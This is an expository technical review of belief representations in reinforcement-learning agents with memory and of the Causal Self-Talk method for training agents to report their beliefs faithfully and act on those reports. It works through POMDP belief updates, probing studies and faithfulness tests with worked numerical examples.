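# Self-models and mechanistic attribution in reinforcement learning agents beyond episodic settings

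## Agents with memory, episodes and partial observation

Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated building or a computer system, and training adjusts it so that it collects more reward. An agent trained this way can perform very well and still have no way to answer "Why did you do that?", the question Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) pose at the start of *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*.

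A good explanation of an agent's action has to use terms that people share, with a meaning fixed by facts about the world (Roy and colleagues call this being grounded), and it also has to identify what produced the action. Suppose the agent has just walked into a blue room. The cause is somewhere among the numbers in its memory, but nobody can find it by reading a printout of them. The sentence "the agent believed the object was in the blue room" is easy to understand, but it may have nothing to do with the computation that moved the agent.

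There are two main ways to look for such an answer. One is to train the agent to build a self-model, a part of itself that describes its internal state, here mainly its beliefs. The other is mechanistic attribution, which works without this training: researchers trace an action back to the internal states and computations that caused it, then change them to confirm the trace. Both methods require knowing what information was available to the agent and what it should have concluded from it.

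### Reward, policy and return

At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action. Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ values a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away at 0.86. If rewards are bounded, any $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite even if the interaction never ends. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Roy and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$, so under this reading their agents plan as if they expected about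 20 more steps.

### Why the agent needs a memory

The state of an environment is everything about it that matters for what happens next. Some agents, such as chess programs, observe the state directly, but most do not. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building where one corridor looks much like another and the wheels sometimes slip. The paper models such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, an observation model $O(x \mid s',a)$ that gives the probability of then observing $x$, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present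 state and action, not on earlier ones.

Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses a small example from earlier work to show how much memory can improve an agent's return. The agent has two actions and cannot tell the two states apart. In each state, one action moves it to the other state for a reward of 1, and the other leaves it in place for a reward of −1. The rewarded action differs between the states. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would move every time, for a return of 10. An agent without memory has to respond to the same observation in the same way, so if it always picks the same action, it can at best move once and then receive −1 on every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing between the actions at random with equal probability raises the expected return to 0. An agent that remembers its last action can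 alternate between the two, which gives a return of 8 even if it starts with the wrong one.

Roy and colleagues write an agent's memory as a variable $m_t$ that a learned function $f$ updates at every step, with a second learned function $h$ turning memory into a policy:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t), \qquad \pi_t = h(m_t)$$

In a recurrent network, $m_t$ is a fixed-length list of numbers that the network rewrites at each step. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, it can be a growing list of encoded past observations. The agents of Roy and colleagues also receive their own last action and reward as input, so $f$ has no separate arguments for them. This notation is useful for explanation because it shows that the past can affect an action only through $m_t$. If something the agent saw 300 steps ago influences what it does now, the memory state contains some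 trace of it.

### What the agent should believe

Storing every observation would be one way to remember, but the record grows without limit. A more compact option is the belief: a probability distribution $b_t(s)$ over the possible states, given all observations and actions so far. When the agent takes action $a_t$ and then observes $x_{t+1}$, the new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{1}{Z}\; O(x_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

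This update uses Bayes' rule once per step. The sum on the right applies the transition model to the old belief to predict the current state. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the actual observation was in that state. Dividing by $Z$, the total over all states, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

DaxDucks, a task used by Roy and colleagues, is a useful example. Four identical ducks with made-up names, such as "dax" and "gavagai", sit in separate rooms around a central room. The agent has to collect the duck named in an instruction, and it can read a duck's name only by entering the room and looking. Each search is a trial. When a trial ends, the agent starts again in the central room with a new instruction, and with probability 0.1 the environment shuffles the names.

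In a simplified case, a single object is in one of four rooms and the agent doesn't yet know which, so each room has probability 1/4. The agent looks into the red room and finds it empty. Nothing moves during a trial, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. The observation "empty" has probability 0 if the object is in the red room and 1 if it is anywhere else. Multiplying each room's probability by this value gives 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 3/4. Dividing by that total raises the probability of each of the other three rooms to 1/3, even though the agent has not entered them.

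Now suppose the agent has seen the object in the blue room, and the trial ends. With probability 0.9 the object stays. With probability 0.1 it moves to a room picked uniformly at random, which may be the blue room again. Before the agent looks anywhere, the belief in the blue room should be

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.925$$

and the belief in each other room $0.1 \times \tfrac14 = 0.025$. No observation caused this change. The belief moved only because the world might have, and it would go on moving through further trials without a look, something that matters a great deal for agents that run for a long time. If the agent then goes to the blue room and finds it empty, the 0.925 drops to zero and the other rooms go back to 1/3 each.

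An agent can choose its best action from its belief alone, without the rest of its history. By the Markov property, the probabilities of all future observations and rewards under any plan depend only on the present state and the plan. An agent that doesn't know the present state can do no better than average over the possible states, and the belief gives the weights for that average. Two agents with different pasts but the same belief therefore have the same prospects and the same best action. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the history. The agent needs the whole distribution, not just the most likely state. A belief of 0.925 in the blue room and a belief of 0.4 in the blue room with 0.2 in each of the others have the same best guess, but in the second case it might be worth giving up a little reward for a hint before setting off.

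All this assumes that we know $T$ and $O$ and can do the calculations. That is easy with four rooms, but Murphy calls computing the belief and the best policy "wildly intractable" in general, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has neither model. It has $f$ instead, and *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives the advantage of a learned memory as not needing a model of the system to update it. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) compare the two updates. Both the belief and the memory state are updated from their own previous value, the last action and the new observation. Since the belief is all an agent needs to act well, training may plausibly push $f$ towards something like the belief update. But this isn't guaranteed, because a network may keep only the part of the belief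 that earns reward, or keep it in a form nobody would recognise.

### Episodes and resets

People often conflate three questions about an agent: whether its task is episodic, whether anyone can reset its environment, and whether anyone can reset its memory.

An episode is a stretch of interaction, such as a single game, after which the environment, and usually the agent's memory, returns to a starting condition. In an episodic task, the agent tries to maximise reward within each episode, and reward after the episode ends doesn't count. A continuing task isn't divided into episodes, so all later reward counts. The two differ in their objective, so a continuing task can still include resets. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested continuing tasks with no resets, with resets under fixed conditions, and with resets that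 the agent controls. In one task, a simulated walking robot that is about to fall returns to its starting position and receives a penalty of 10. Its later reward still counts, so the task remains continuing even if the environment resets hundreds of times.

Whether an environment can be reset is a practical matter. Simulators are easy to reset. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that resetting a robot takes a hand-coded routine or a person who puts it back. Wan and colleagues give inventory management and investment as cases where the designer doesn't control the environment and so cannot reset it.

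The agent's memory $m_t$ is data in a computer, so an engineer can reset it to its initial value $m_0$ at any step, whatever state the environment is in, or keep it when the environment resets. Murphy writes that an agent "typically" reinitialises its state when a new episode begins, but there are well-known exceptions. In *RL$^2$* (2016), a method for training agents that adapt quickly to new tasks, the memory carries over between episodes of the same task and is cleared only when the task changes. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two resets in its equations, where the environment's state resets at the end of an episode and the memory continues from where it was.

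*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) compares an agent that keeps its memory between episodes with one that loses its memory but receives the current task's identity in each observation from the second episode on. The two agents learned at a similar rate and ended up behaving similarly. This suggests, but does not prove, that the first agent's memory carried a belief about the current task from one episode to the next.

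DaxDucks mixes these cases. An episode lasts 5,000 steps and contains many trials. Between trials, the agent's body returns to the central room, the ducks mostly keep their names, and the agent's memory carries over. But in some tests, Roy and colleagues also reset the memory to $m_0$ at the start of a trial in the middle of an episode. In the earlier example of a single object last seen in the blue room, someone who had kept a record would still assign that room a probability of 0.925. An agent whose memory has been reset should assign 1/4 to each room, unless information reaches it some other way.

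Agents built on language models fit the same description. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) and *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) treat them as agents in partially observed decision processes. The observations may be text, such as the output of a command. The memory is the interaction history, but the agent can use only a bounded window of it. When an early message drops out of that window, the agent loses part of its memory, even though the files the message described are still on disk.

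### Reports and how to test them

To turn an agent's memory into a report, researchers train a decoder, a function that reads a chosen quantity out of the memory state. In DaxDucks, the decoder takes $m_t$ and returns a report $z_t$, such as a probability of 0.9 that the duck named "dax" is in the blue room. The training data pair memory states with the true locations. A linear decoder used only for analysis is called a probe. A successful decoder shows that the memory contains the information, but the policy may not use it. For example, an agent's memory could contain the colour of the last wall it passed without that colour ever affecting where it goes.

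Researchers have to intervene to find out what the policy actually uses. They set an internal variable or a message to a chosen value and see what changes. For example, they might replace the report "blue room" with "red room" and watch which way the agent turns.

Roy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness on this basis. Correlational faithfulness is how well a report matches what the agent then does when nobody changes anything. To measure it, they recorded which outer room the agent entered next when it was in the central room. The score was the probability that the report had given to that room for the requested duck. If the report puts 0.9 on the blue room and the agent goes there, the score is 0.9, even if an unseen shuffle has moved the duck elsewhere.

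Causal faithfulness is how closely an agent's behaviour follows a report that has been substituted for its original one. At the start of each trial, Roy and colleagues inserted a message giving a randomly chosen room as the requested duck's location, then measured how often the agent went to that room next. With four rooms, an agent that ignored the message would match it about one time in four. The agent's memory was reset at the start of these trials, so it had no older evidence to weigh against the message.

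An ordinary decoder does very well on the correlational test but fails the causal one, because no path runs from its output $z_t$ back into $m_{t+1}$. A car's speedometer has the same limitation. The needle follows the speed, but pushing it by hand does not make the car go faster. Causal Self-Talk, the training method that Roy and colleagues propose, adds a path from the output back into memory and trains the agent to depend on it, by using the agent's reports to inform copies of itself with older memory states.

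## What an agent's memory comes to represent about the world

A decoder can turn an agent's memory state into a useful report only if that state contains useful information. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent on reward and does not explicitly teach it to track where things are. Any information about the world in its memory is therefore there because it helped earn reward or because nothing removed it.

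### Why training for value favours beliefs

Many agents learn by estimating value, which is the return they can expect. In Q-learning, a network takes the memory state and outputs a number $Q(m_t, a)$ for each action $a$. This number estimates the return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

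$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(m_{t+1}, a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate one step later. Beliefs appear nowhere in this procedure.

Belief-like representations are hard to avoid because the belief update and the network's memory update have the same form. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, point out that the belief update is a function with fixed parameters, while the network's parameters are learned in training. A large enough network could therefore learn to compute or approximate the belief update.

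Training should push an agent's memory toward representing its belief. The belief is all the agent needs from its history, so the network can store two histories that lead to the same belief as one memory state without losing anything useful. But if two histories lead to beliefs with different Q-values, they have to leave different memory states, because otherwise the network outputs the same estimates for both and is wrong about at least one.

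This pressure only covers differences that matter for reward. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a version of this for any agent with a memory, whether or not it computes anything like a belief. Suppose the agent reaches a place that looks the same under two hidden conditions but calls for different actions, such as a crossroads with treasure to the left in one case and to the right in the other. Let $\rho$ be the minimum probability that a good agent reaches this place, $\Delta$ the value lost by choosing wrongly there, $t$ the time of arrival and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the agent's return falls short of the best possible. If $t$ is the same under both conditions, the distributions of memory states at the crossroads must differ by at least

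$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\Delta}$$

in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For an agent that always gets there, with $\Delta = 1$, $\gamma^t = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the minimum is 0.8. The theorem places no such demand on hidden conditions that call for the same action.

### Beliefs in recurrent networks

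Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks trained by Q-learning learn to track the belief. In one of their tasks, the T-Maze, the agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads and must turn up or down to find a treasure worth 4. Only the first observation shows which turn leads to the treasure, so the agent has to remember it until the crossroads.

They measured the mutual information between memory state and belief, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

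$$I(m;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(m,b)}{p(m)\,p(b)}\right]$$

These probabilities are not available for a neural network's memory, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the quantity. This network receives pairs of memory states and beliefs, some from the same moment and some shuffled, and learns to score the matching pairs higher. The better it separates matching pairs from shuffled ones, the more information about the belief the memory must contain. Its scores give a lower bound on the quantity, in bits.

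With a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 51 positions in either of two mazes, so identifying its exact situation takes $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. Mutual information rose during training, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Across the measurements, the linear correlation between information and return was 0.82, compared with 0.53 in a corridor of length 100 and 0.55 in a version where the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time. Both quantities rise with training, which would produce some correlation on its own. But at the same stage of training, the network types that earned less reward also had less information about the belief.

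The networks stored 6.5 bits, although choosing the correct turn takes only one, probably because they were learning values as well as actions. With the task's discount factor of 0.98, a treasure 50 steps away is worth about 1.5 now and a treasure 10 steps away about 3.3, so estimating the value correctly requires knowing how far along the corridor the agent is. Lambrechts and colleagues also say that Q-values generally require a richer summary of the past than the best policy does.

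In their other main task, Mountain Hike, the agent walks over a mountain and gets only noisy readings of its altitude. The exact belief is too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of guesses about the state. Mutual information and return again rose together, with a linear correlation of 0.59. In a harder version where the agent doesn't know which way it is facing, return increased sharply as the mutual information rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

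Hennig and colleagues trained networks that took no actions to predict reward in tasks neuroscientists had earlier given to mice. In the first task, a reward always followed an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In the second, the reward failed to arrive on 10% of trials, so an observer who had smelled the odour should become more doubtful as time passed. The correct belief in these tasks is a distribution over 25 states. After training 12 networks with 50 units on each task, the researchers fitted a linear readout from the units to the belief. On new data, the readout explained 0.61 of the variance of the belief in the first task and 0.67 in the second, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 before the networks were trained. The training target was a single number per step, so the networks were not given the 25 probabilities.

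A good decoding score is weak evidence that training has built a belief, because scores are already high before training. Even a recurrent network with random weights retains traces of its recent inputs, and a readout can be trained to decode them. Hennig and colleagues found that, with suitable random weights, networks whose recurrent part was untrained could support good estimates of both value and belief. The trained networks differed in how their memory changed over time. The belief should take longer to return to its resting state after an odour than after a reward, and this pattern appeared in every trained network but not in the untrained ones.

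An agent can estimate value accurately without a belief-like representation. Networks with just two units learned to predict reward about as well as an explicit belief model, but their units encoded much less of the belief. Larger networks developed more belief-like representations.

Both studies trained networks to estimate value. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes a simulated drone that learned to avoid other aircraft through policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the policy directly. The paper reports that linear probes of the memory state could recover the drone's position, its distance from the nearest intruder, and information no longer present in the current observation.

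### Belief geometry in transformers

Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), not to earn reward. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tokens from artificial processes with hidden states. For a process with three hidden states, a belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Over many token sequences, the correct beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations, which are 64 numbers per token, to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the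 fractal.

In a second process, different beliefs often lead to the same prediction for the next token. A network could merge these beliefs without making its next prediction any worse, but the transformer represented them separately. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The researchers had to combine several layers to find this geometry, because the last layer did not contain all of it.

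Later work used less artificial data. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a small neural network probe reached about 98%. Hand rank follows from known cards, so these results mainly test whether the model keeps track of what it has seen. Equity, the chance of winning when the opponents' cards are hidden, is a better test of belief. Probe estimates of equity correlated moderately with the simulated values (0.59) and were best in the early layers. Because the study used only probes, it does not show whether the model's predictions depend on this information.

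In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote ordinary text while a hidden variable shifted its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the variable stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring position on a ring. A second model, trained from scratch on this text, learned to track the variable. A linear probe explained 0.49 of the variance of the correct belief and identified the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

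The same study's control model learned from text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states instead of a neighbour, yet its $R^2$ on the ring documents was still 0.41. Most of the main model's score therefore seems to come from recognising the current state in the recent text. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the model having learned how the variable moves. The average activations for the eight states give clearer evidence of this learning. They contained a ring in the correct order, which fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control model the correct order did not fit unusually well.

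These findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents. Anything in the past that changes the probability of a later token is useful for prediction, but an agent's reward may depend on much less of the past.

### Information that earns no reward

To test whether memory retains irrelevant information, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to their tasks that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy readings of them. During training, the agent's memory came to hold less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. With four extra variables, though, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

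Irrelevant history can also keep affecting an agent. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built two versions of each video game, one that shows the full state on the screen and one that hides part of it. When the screen shows everything, earlier frames should not influence the value estimate. They measured how sensitive the estimate was to each past frame and found that the influence spread across the whole history, for every type of memory and every game they tested. They also showed that an unusual event could contaminate the memory and disturb the agent's behaviour long afterwards.

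An agent sometimes also needs information that does not directly affect reward. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, give a small example with two hidden bits. Reward depends only on the first bit, and the agent observes only whether the two bits differ. If the agent already knows the second bit, it must keep that knowledge to learn the first bit from the next observation, which is uninformative on its own.

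In their main experiments, the researchers took networks that had learned to track a complete belief by predicting tokens and trained them further on a task that depended on only part of it. In transformers without weight decay, a technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights, information that the new task ignored but next-token prediction still needed remained more than 90% as decodable as before. Ignored information that mattered only for later tokens remained 57% to 100% as decodable. Decodability fell to about 1% or less only with strong weight decay over 50,000 training steps, and only for information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction needed.

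This seems to conflict with the steady decline in the T-Maze, but Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so nothing in earlier training had pushed those networks to represent the drifting variables well. Part of the difference may also come from measurement. Li and colleagues found that further training often shrank the ignored information to a tiny share of the network's activity without removing it. In one case, a linear readout could still recover it with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but a new readout with a limited number of training steps did no better than on an untrained network. The neural estimator used for the T-Maze might also miss such faint information. Similarly, if a decoder trained to produce an agent's reports fails, the information may be gone or may just be very hard to find.

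### Decodable information that goes unused

An agent's decisions may not depend on information that a decoder can recover from its memory. Li and colleagues tested this by swapping token histories that differed only in the part that did not affect the reward, then checking whether the network's decision changed. After supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), this reward-irrelevant information was 98% as decodable as before in a transformer, but its effect on decisions had dropped to 15% of the original level. In a recurrent network, half of one kind of reward-irrelevant information was still decodable, but the network's memory update had almost stopped using it.

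Reinforcement learning could have the same effect. Policy-gradient training without a penalty for moving away from the original model made small transformers always give the same answer, regardless of the history, even though other answers were rewarded equally. The transformers still contained the information behind their earlier preferences, and they kept using it when the penalty was strong enough.

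Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found a similar split in models that recommend flights. The model sees which flights a user has chosen over several rounds and has to work out what the user cares about. The researchers trained one model on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the user's true choices. They then inserted a different belief about the user into each model's activations and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The first model scored 0.77 and the second scored 0.52, close to chance, although the second model's activations did encode beliefs. An exact calculation using those decoded beliefs matched the ideal assistant 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own recommendations.

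Even in the first model, the belief could be decoded from the upper layers, where changing it had no effect, perhaps because earlier layers had already used it. A probe on the upper layers would still have made the belief look important.

A belief can also take a form that is hard for a policy to learn from. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) supplied the agent with a belief, usually as 100 weighted guesses from a particle filter, so that it didn't have to form one. An encoder compressed these guesses into a list of numbers for the policy. The researchers compared nine encoders on eight tasks, keeping the filter and learning algorithm the same.

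Some encoders learned from reward alone. Others first learned to reconstruct the belief or to predict a quantity relevant to the task. The table shows results for one encoder, the Set Transformer, which compares the guesses with one another before compressing them. The results are success rates, except for Beacon Sweep, where they are the share of survivors found. After either kind of pretraining, the encoder's weights stayed fixed while the policy learned.

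| Task | What the agent must do | Reward alone | Reconstruction first | Task-specific prediction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Sweep | Reach all five survivors | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Faint Beacon | Reach the survivor with the least frequent signal | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Diffuse Beacon | Reach the survivor with the most scattered signal | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Odd–Even | Identify a hidden whole number | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
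| Lantern Ant Tag | Search for and tag a moving target | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Learning to reconstruct the belief was enough to find most of the survivors in Beacon Sweep, but it barely helped pick out the faint or diffuse signal. Those tasks require comparing clusters of guesses, and an encoding can describe where the clusters are without making them easy to compare. As Gupta and colleagues conclude, an encoding that reconstructs a belief well is not necessarily a good input for control.

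Lantern Ant Tag shows that task-specific training can hurt performance. The target is out of sight for most of the episode, and the encoder was pretrained to predict its position. A single best guess omits how uncertain the agent is, information it needs to search well. With another encoder, Deep Sets, success fell from 0.59 with reward alone to 0.30 after this pretraining.

### What a report can express

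A report $z_t$ that a decoder computes from $m_t$ cannot contain more information about the agent's current situation than $m_t$ does. The decoder can add general knowledge from its own training data, such as how often an object is in each room, but it can't recover what the agent has forgotten. In DaxDucks, remembering where all four ducks are helps the agent earn reward, because the next instruction may name any of them, but there is no obvious benefit to remembering which duck it collected six trials ago. If the memory has lost that information, a well-trained decoder can only report each duck's average odds of having been collected.

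An agent with a wider range of goals would have reason to keep more in memory. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the memory is good enough to predict values for a suitable set of extra goals, someone could decode from it approximately how the environment responds to each action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved earlier that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals, someone can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment by questioning it about its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to partially observed environments and to agents that act partly at random. These results do not cover an agent with one narrow task.

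The more direct option is to train the memory to hold what the report should contain. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest rewarding a network for high mutual information between its memory and the belief, but leave this for future work. Such training would let the decoder recover more information from the memory, though the policy could still leave that information unused.

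## Training an agent to report its beliefs and act on the reports

A decoder can read out a belief that the policy never uses, so Causal Self-Talk changes the agent itself. During training, the agent repeatedly loses its recent memory and must continue from its latest report, so it learns to act on the report. The method came out of a practical complaint by Roy and colleagues, who observed in 2022 that most developers of deep learning systems did not use explanation methods at all and set out what a method would need for developers to adopt it.

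### Five requirements

An explanation has to be grounded, so that people know what its terms refer to. The method should be flexible enough to produce explanations in different forms (a category, a graph, a sentence) and for different kinds of agent. It should be minimally interfering, because developers are unlikely to adopt anything that makes their systems perform worse. It should be scalable, so that a solution for a small network also works for a large one. And it should be faithful to what happens inside the agent. Roy and colleagues consider a causal model the gold standard of faithfulness, because people can check it by changing something in it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

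By their account, each older approach gave up at least one of these:

| Approach | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Use the network's own internal states as the explanation | Grounding and flexibility |
| Attribute a decision to parts of the input or to training examples | Flexibility, and in some cases faithfulness |
| Build the network so that its intermediate values have preset meanings | Minimal interference, and to some extent flexibility and scalability |
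| Take a trained network apart by hand | Scalability, and usually grounding and flexibility |
| Train a decoder | Faithfulness |

The complaint about networks with preset meanings looks less serious than it did in 2022. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent whose decisions pass through a layer of concepts, with no measurable loss of performance from adding the layer. When the researchers replaced the concept assigned to a position with a different one, the agent's move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 cases. However, the test counts any change of move, whether or not the new move fits the new concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) also point out, in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, that a component trained to predict a concept can carry other information, which someone editing the concept may unknowingly change.

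Roy and colleagues argue that an agent's memory states are not grounded and that forcing them into a readable form would interfere with the agent, so explaining the agent requires a separate model of it. This model has to be trained, because building it by hand doesn't scale. Checking the model means changing it and looking for a matching change in the agent, so the model must be able to influence the agent. The most direct way is to give the model's output to the agent as an input.

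### Why feeding the report back is not enough

A decoder $g$ turns the memory state $m_t$ into a probability distribution over possible reports, $q_t = g(m_t)$, and the report $z_t$ is a random draw from that distribution. During training, the simulator supplies the right answer, such as the room where the duck named "dax" is, and the loss is $-\log q_t(\text{right answer})$.

This loss is lowest on average when the decoder gives each room the probability that the duck is there, given the memory state. Suppose the memory records only that the agent saw the duck in the blue room one trial ago. In training, the duck is still in the blue room 92.5% of the time when the agent has that memory, so the best distribution gives the blue room a probability of 0.925. Training on the duck's true location can therefore produce reports of uncertain beliefs. However, these are the probabilities the memory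 supports, and the policy may not use them. An agent that always searched the rooms clockwise, whatever it remembered, could have an equally good decoder.

The obvious repair is to feed the report back in along with the next observation:

$$m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_t)$$

Roy and colleagues call this a re-routed decoder. The report now has a path to behaviour, but training gives the agent no reason to use it. The report comes from $m_t$, and the agent still has $m_t$, so the only thing the report adds is the randomness of the draw. In the example, an agent that trusts its memory goes to the blue room and is right 92.5% of the time. If it went wherever the drawn report pointed, it would be right only when the draw happened to match the duck's location, with probability

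$$0.925^2 + 3 \times 0.025^2 \approx 0.858$$

Reward therefore favours ignoring the report.

Causal Self-Talk takes the memory away. At step $t$, the agent produces its report $z_t$ from its full memory. The training procedure then replaces $m_t$ with $m_{t'}$, a memory state from earlier in the same episode, and computes the next memory and policy from this old state, the fresh report and the next observation:

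$$m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_{t'}), \qquad \pi_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')} = h\big(m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')}\big)$$

The superscript marks quantities that follow from the replacement. Roy and colleagues call them counterfactual because they describe what the agent would remember and do if it had forgotten everything since $t'$. If $t'$ comes before the agent first saw any duck, the old memory supports only a probability of 1/4 for each room. In that case, following the report raises the agent's chance of picking the right room from 0.25 to 0.858, so training will teach the agent to follow the report.

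The agent with its full memory can be seen as a speaker and the agent with the old memory as a listener. A message is useful only if the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. An agent talking to itself has no such gap in knowledge until someone creates one, whereas gaps arise naturally between separate agents. In a hunting task from *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), each agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch of a grid and learns, from descriptions that a rule-based program generates, to tell the others where it sees prey. Its partners see different patches, so they have a use for its messages from the start.

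A drawn report names a single room but leaves out how sure the speaker was, so the listener can learn only how reliable such reports are on average.

### Three ways to train the listener

The counterfactual update doesn't say what the agent should do with the message. Roy and colleagues tried three objectives.

In the reward version, CST-RL, the agent really does lose its memory in the middle of a task and has to go on acting. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises the expected return from that point,

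$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

with the agent choosing its actions from the counterfactual policy. This is simple to build. If $t' = 0$, the procedure only has to wipe the whole memory now and then. It needs extra experience, however, because the agent has to live through the consequences of each replacement in the environment.

The memory reconstruction version, CST-MR, asks the listener to recover the memory state that the agent would have had without the replacement. It adds this term to the training loss:

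$$\mathcal{L}_{MR} = \left\lVert m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')} - m_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

The policy distillation version, CST-PD, asks only that the listener behave as the agent would have behaved:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PD} = \sum_{\Delta t > 0} \gamma(\Delta t)\; D_{KL}\!\left(\pi_{t+\Delta t} \,\big\Vert\, \pi_{t+\Delta t}^{(t\leftarrow t')}\right)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far the counterfactual policy's action probabilities are from the original ones (0 if they are identical), and $\gamma(\Delta t)$ sets how much each later step counts.

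Reconstruction and distillation need no new experience. The training procedure recomputes a recorded stretch of the agent's history with an old memory state and compares the two versions. It can use any pair of an earlier and a later step, so an episode of 5,000 steps provides about 12.5 million pairs, although neighbouring pairs will often be nearly the same.

The distillation loss penalises unimportant differences in behaviour, such as a small difference in how the agent turns its head, as well as important ones, such as which room it heads for. Roy and colleagues suggest that better imitation methods might capture more of what matters.

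Reconstruction is even harder, because the message may be much smaller than the memory. The DaxDucks agent's memory is a recurrent network with 512 units. A message that assigns each of four ducks to one of four rooms carries at most 8 bits, and a sentence about one duck's room carries 2 bits. Everything else in the memory must come from the old state and the next observation. Roy and colleagues also expect difficulty when the memory is very large or varies in length, as it does in a transformer.

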